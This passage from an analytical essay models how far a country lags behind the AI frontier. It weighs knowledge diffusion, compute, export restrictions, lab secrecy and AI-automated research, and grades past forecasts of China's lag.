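The tripling of knowledge used above fits this assumption. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. If algorithms and other inputs contribute equally to a tenfold gain, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

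The estimated lag depends heavily on whose compute goes into the formula. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has five times as much AI compute as China, which would put China about eight months behind from compute alone. But it also describes a scenario in which China merges its efforts into one project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. That would reduce the lag from compute to between two and four months.

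### A hypothetical country

A hypothetical middle-sized country has good universities and one serious AI laboratory, which trains its own models from scratch. The laboratory's compute is a tenth of the leading American laboratory's and is growing at the same rate. Home research is 0.2. Diffusion is 2.0, of which published models supply 0.8, papers 0.6, people 0.3 and foreign AI services 0.3.

Foreign governments then cut off their AI services and stop admitting the country's researchers, which lowers φ by 0.6. A second supplier offers services and training that restore 0.2, so φ falls to 1.6 overall. In a worse case, the second supplier also withdraws its help and no foreign developer publishes new models. That leaves only papers, and φ falls to 0.6.

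| Situation | φ | Lag from knowledge | Lag from compute | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before isolation | 2.0 | 1.9 months | 12 months | 13.9 months |
| Services and people cut off, second supplier helps | 1.6 | 2.3 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Only papers left | 0.6 | 4.8 months | 12 months | 16.8 months |
| Everything closed | 0 | grows by 4.7 months a year | 12 months | no steady value |

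The first wave of restrictions delays the laboratory by less than half a month, and the worse case delays it by about three months. A shortage of compute delays it far more than either. These results depend on the invented shares, which are easy to change. If the share supplied by papers were only 0.2, the lag from knowledge in the worse case would be 8.9 months.

Isolation eventually adds three months to the lag of the AI the country builds and ten months to the lag of the AI it uses. Before isolation, the country can download a foreign open-weight model that is perhaps seven months behind the frontier, which is better than anything its own laboratory can build. The first restrictions don't change this. When foreign developers stop publishing such models, the best downloaded one gets older each month until the laboratory's own models overtake it. By then, the users' lag has grown from seven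 months to about 17.

A laboratory that builds on foreign model parameters would lose more from isolation. If using them cut its compute needs about tenfold, as Yandex reported for its Qwen-based model, losing access to new models could add as much as a year to the lag from compute.

### When the leaders publish less

Historical cases are a weaker guide to AI partly because leading laboratories have become more secretive. Google published the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI later kept o1's method secret.

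Secrecy also slows diffusion to open countries, so it can lengthen everyone's lag while reducing the extra delay from isolation. Suppose an open country has no home research and a φ of 2, half of which comes from papers. Losing access to papers raises its lag from 4.8 months to 8.1, an increase of 3.3 months. If secrecy halves what papers contribute, the open country's lag rises to 6.0 months, and losing access to papers then raises it to 8.1, an increase of only 2.1 months.

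By contrast, a country that can read foreign papers but has little contact with foreign researchers, like the early Soviet Union, may lose more today than its access to journals suggests. The AI Futures Project argues that laboratories' algorithmic secrets still leak, mainly because competitors hire each other's researchers, study each other's models and sometimes steal. If so, knowledge that is no longer published now spreads through people and AI services.

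Laboratories can also keep a finished model to themselves for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival firms that see each other's capabilities only after a delay, and finds that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the catch-up model, if followers learn nothing until release, each month of delay adds a full month to their steady lag. Leaks and espionage would reduce the added lag.

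### When AI does part of the research

AI now does some of the work of improving AI, so a country that lacks good models may do slower AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the leading companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision grew from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

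These shares don't directly measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still do the other 74%. Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow progress, including months-long training runs and limited compute for experiments. They still think the available evidence, though limited and mixed, is consistent with a dramatic acceleration.

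*AI 2027* measures such help with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a laboratory makes as much research progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Applying it to a follower with home research of 0.55 gives:

| Who gets the 1.5 multiplier | Steady lag if φ = 1 | Growth of the lag if φ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 4.8 months | 0.50 months per month |
| Leader only | 5.4 months | 0.67 months per month |
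| Leader and follower | 4.4 months | 0.50 months per month |

AI assistance therefore does the most harm to a follower that can neither share it nor copy its results. Open-weight models can supply much of the same help, so they are even more valuable to an isolated country. A follower might also use AI to reproduce foreign results faster, which would raise φ.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents the stronger claim that once AI does all the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The catch-up model partly supports this. If the frontier keeps accelerating, the gap in capability keeps widening even while channels are open. But the lag in months may shrink even as the gap widens, so a widening gap doesn't by itself show that a follower has lost contact with the leader. The gap would matter to a military planner who fears a rival's decisive advantage,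 while the lag would matter to a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous capability will spread.

Compute limits how much a follower can gain from AI researchers, which need chips to run on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this will increasingly become an advantage in research speed. More researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a thousandfold increase in top-quality researchers would make progress only 25 times faster. Forecasters should therefore lower their estimate of home research for a country short of chips, even if it has the same models as everyone else.

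### How past forecasts did

*AI 2027* put China's leading company about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026. Measured lags for most of that year were between five and eight months, so this was a good forecast. Six months may have been too short if the forecast included models that American companies were using internally but hadn't released.

Several other parts of the scenario were less accurate. *AI 2027* had the Chinese government start merging its AI companies' research into a single national effort in mid-2026. In November, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) instead described a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The scenario also put the other leading companies three to nine months behind the top American one. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the top American companies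 were zero to two months apart, and that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the expected pace.

If that slower pace continued into 2026, a six-month lag contained only about two thirds as much progress as the scenario implied, so the forecast overestimated the gap even though it was right about the lag. Being right about the lag also doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the forecast, since a forecaster who had simply used the seven-month average from 2023 to 2025 would have done about as well.

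Other forecasts tended to favour China. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese models were three to six months behind. Alibaba's best model in July was that far behind, but the lag had grown to about eight months by the end of the year. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard. At the report's last update, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, but not first place.

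Forecasters can use newer forecasts to test whether the restrictions of late 2026 have made a difference. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that score by 23 April 2026, so a Chinese model that only just met the deadline would be at least ten months behind. If no Chinese model reaches 160 by the deadline, the lag will have grown well beyond its recent average, and forecasters will have to estimate how much of the increase came from lost chips and how much from lost information.
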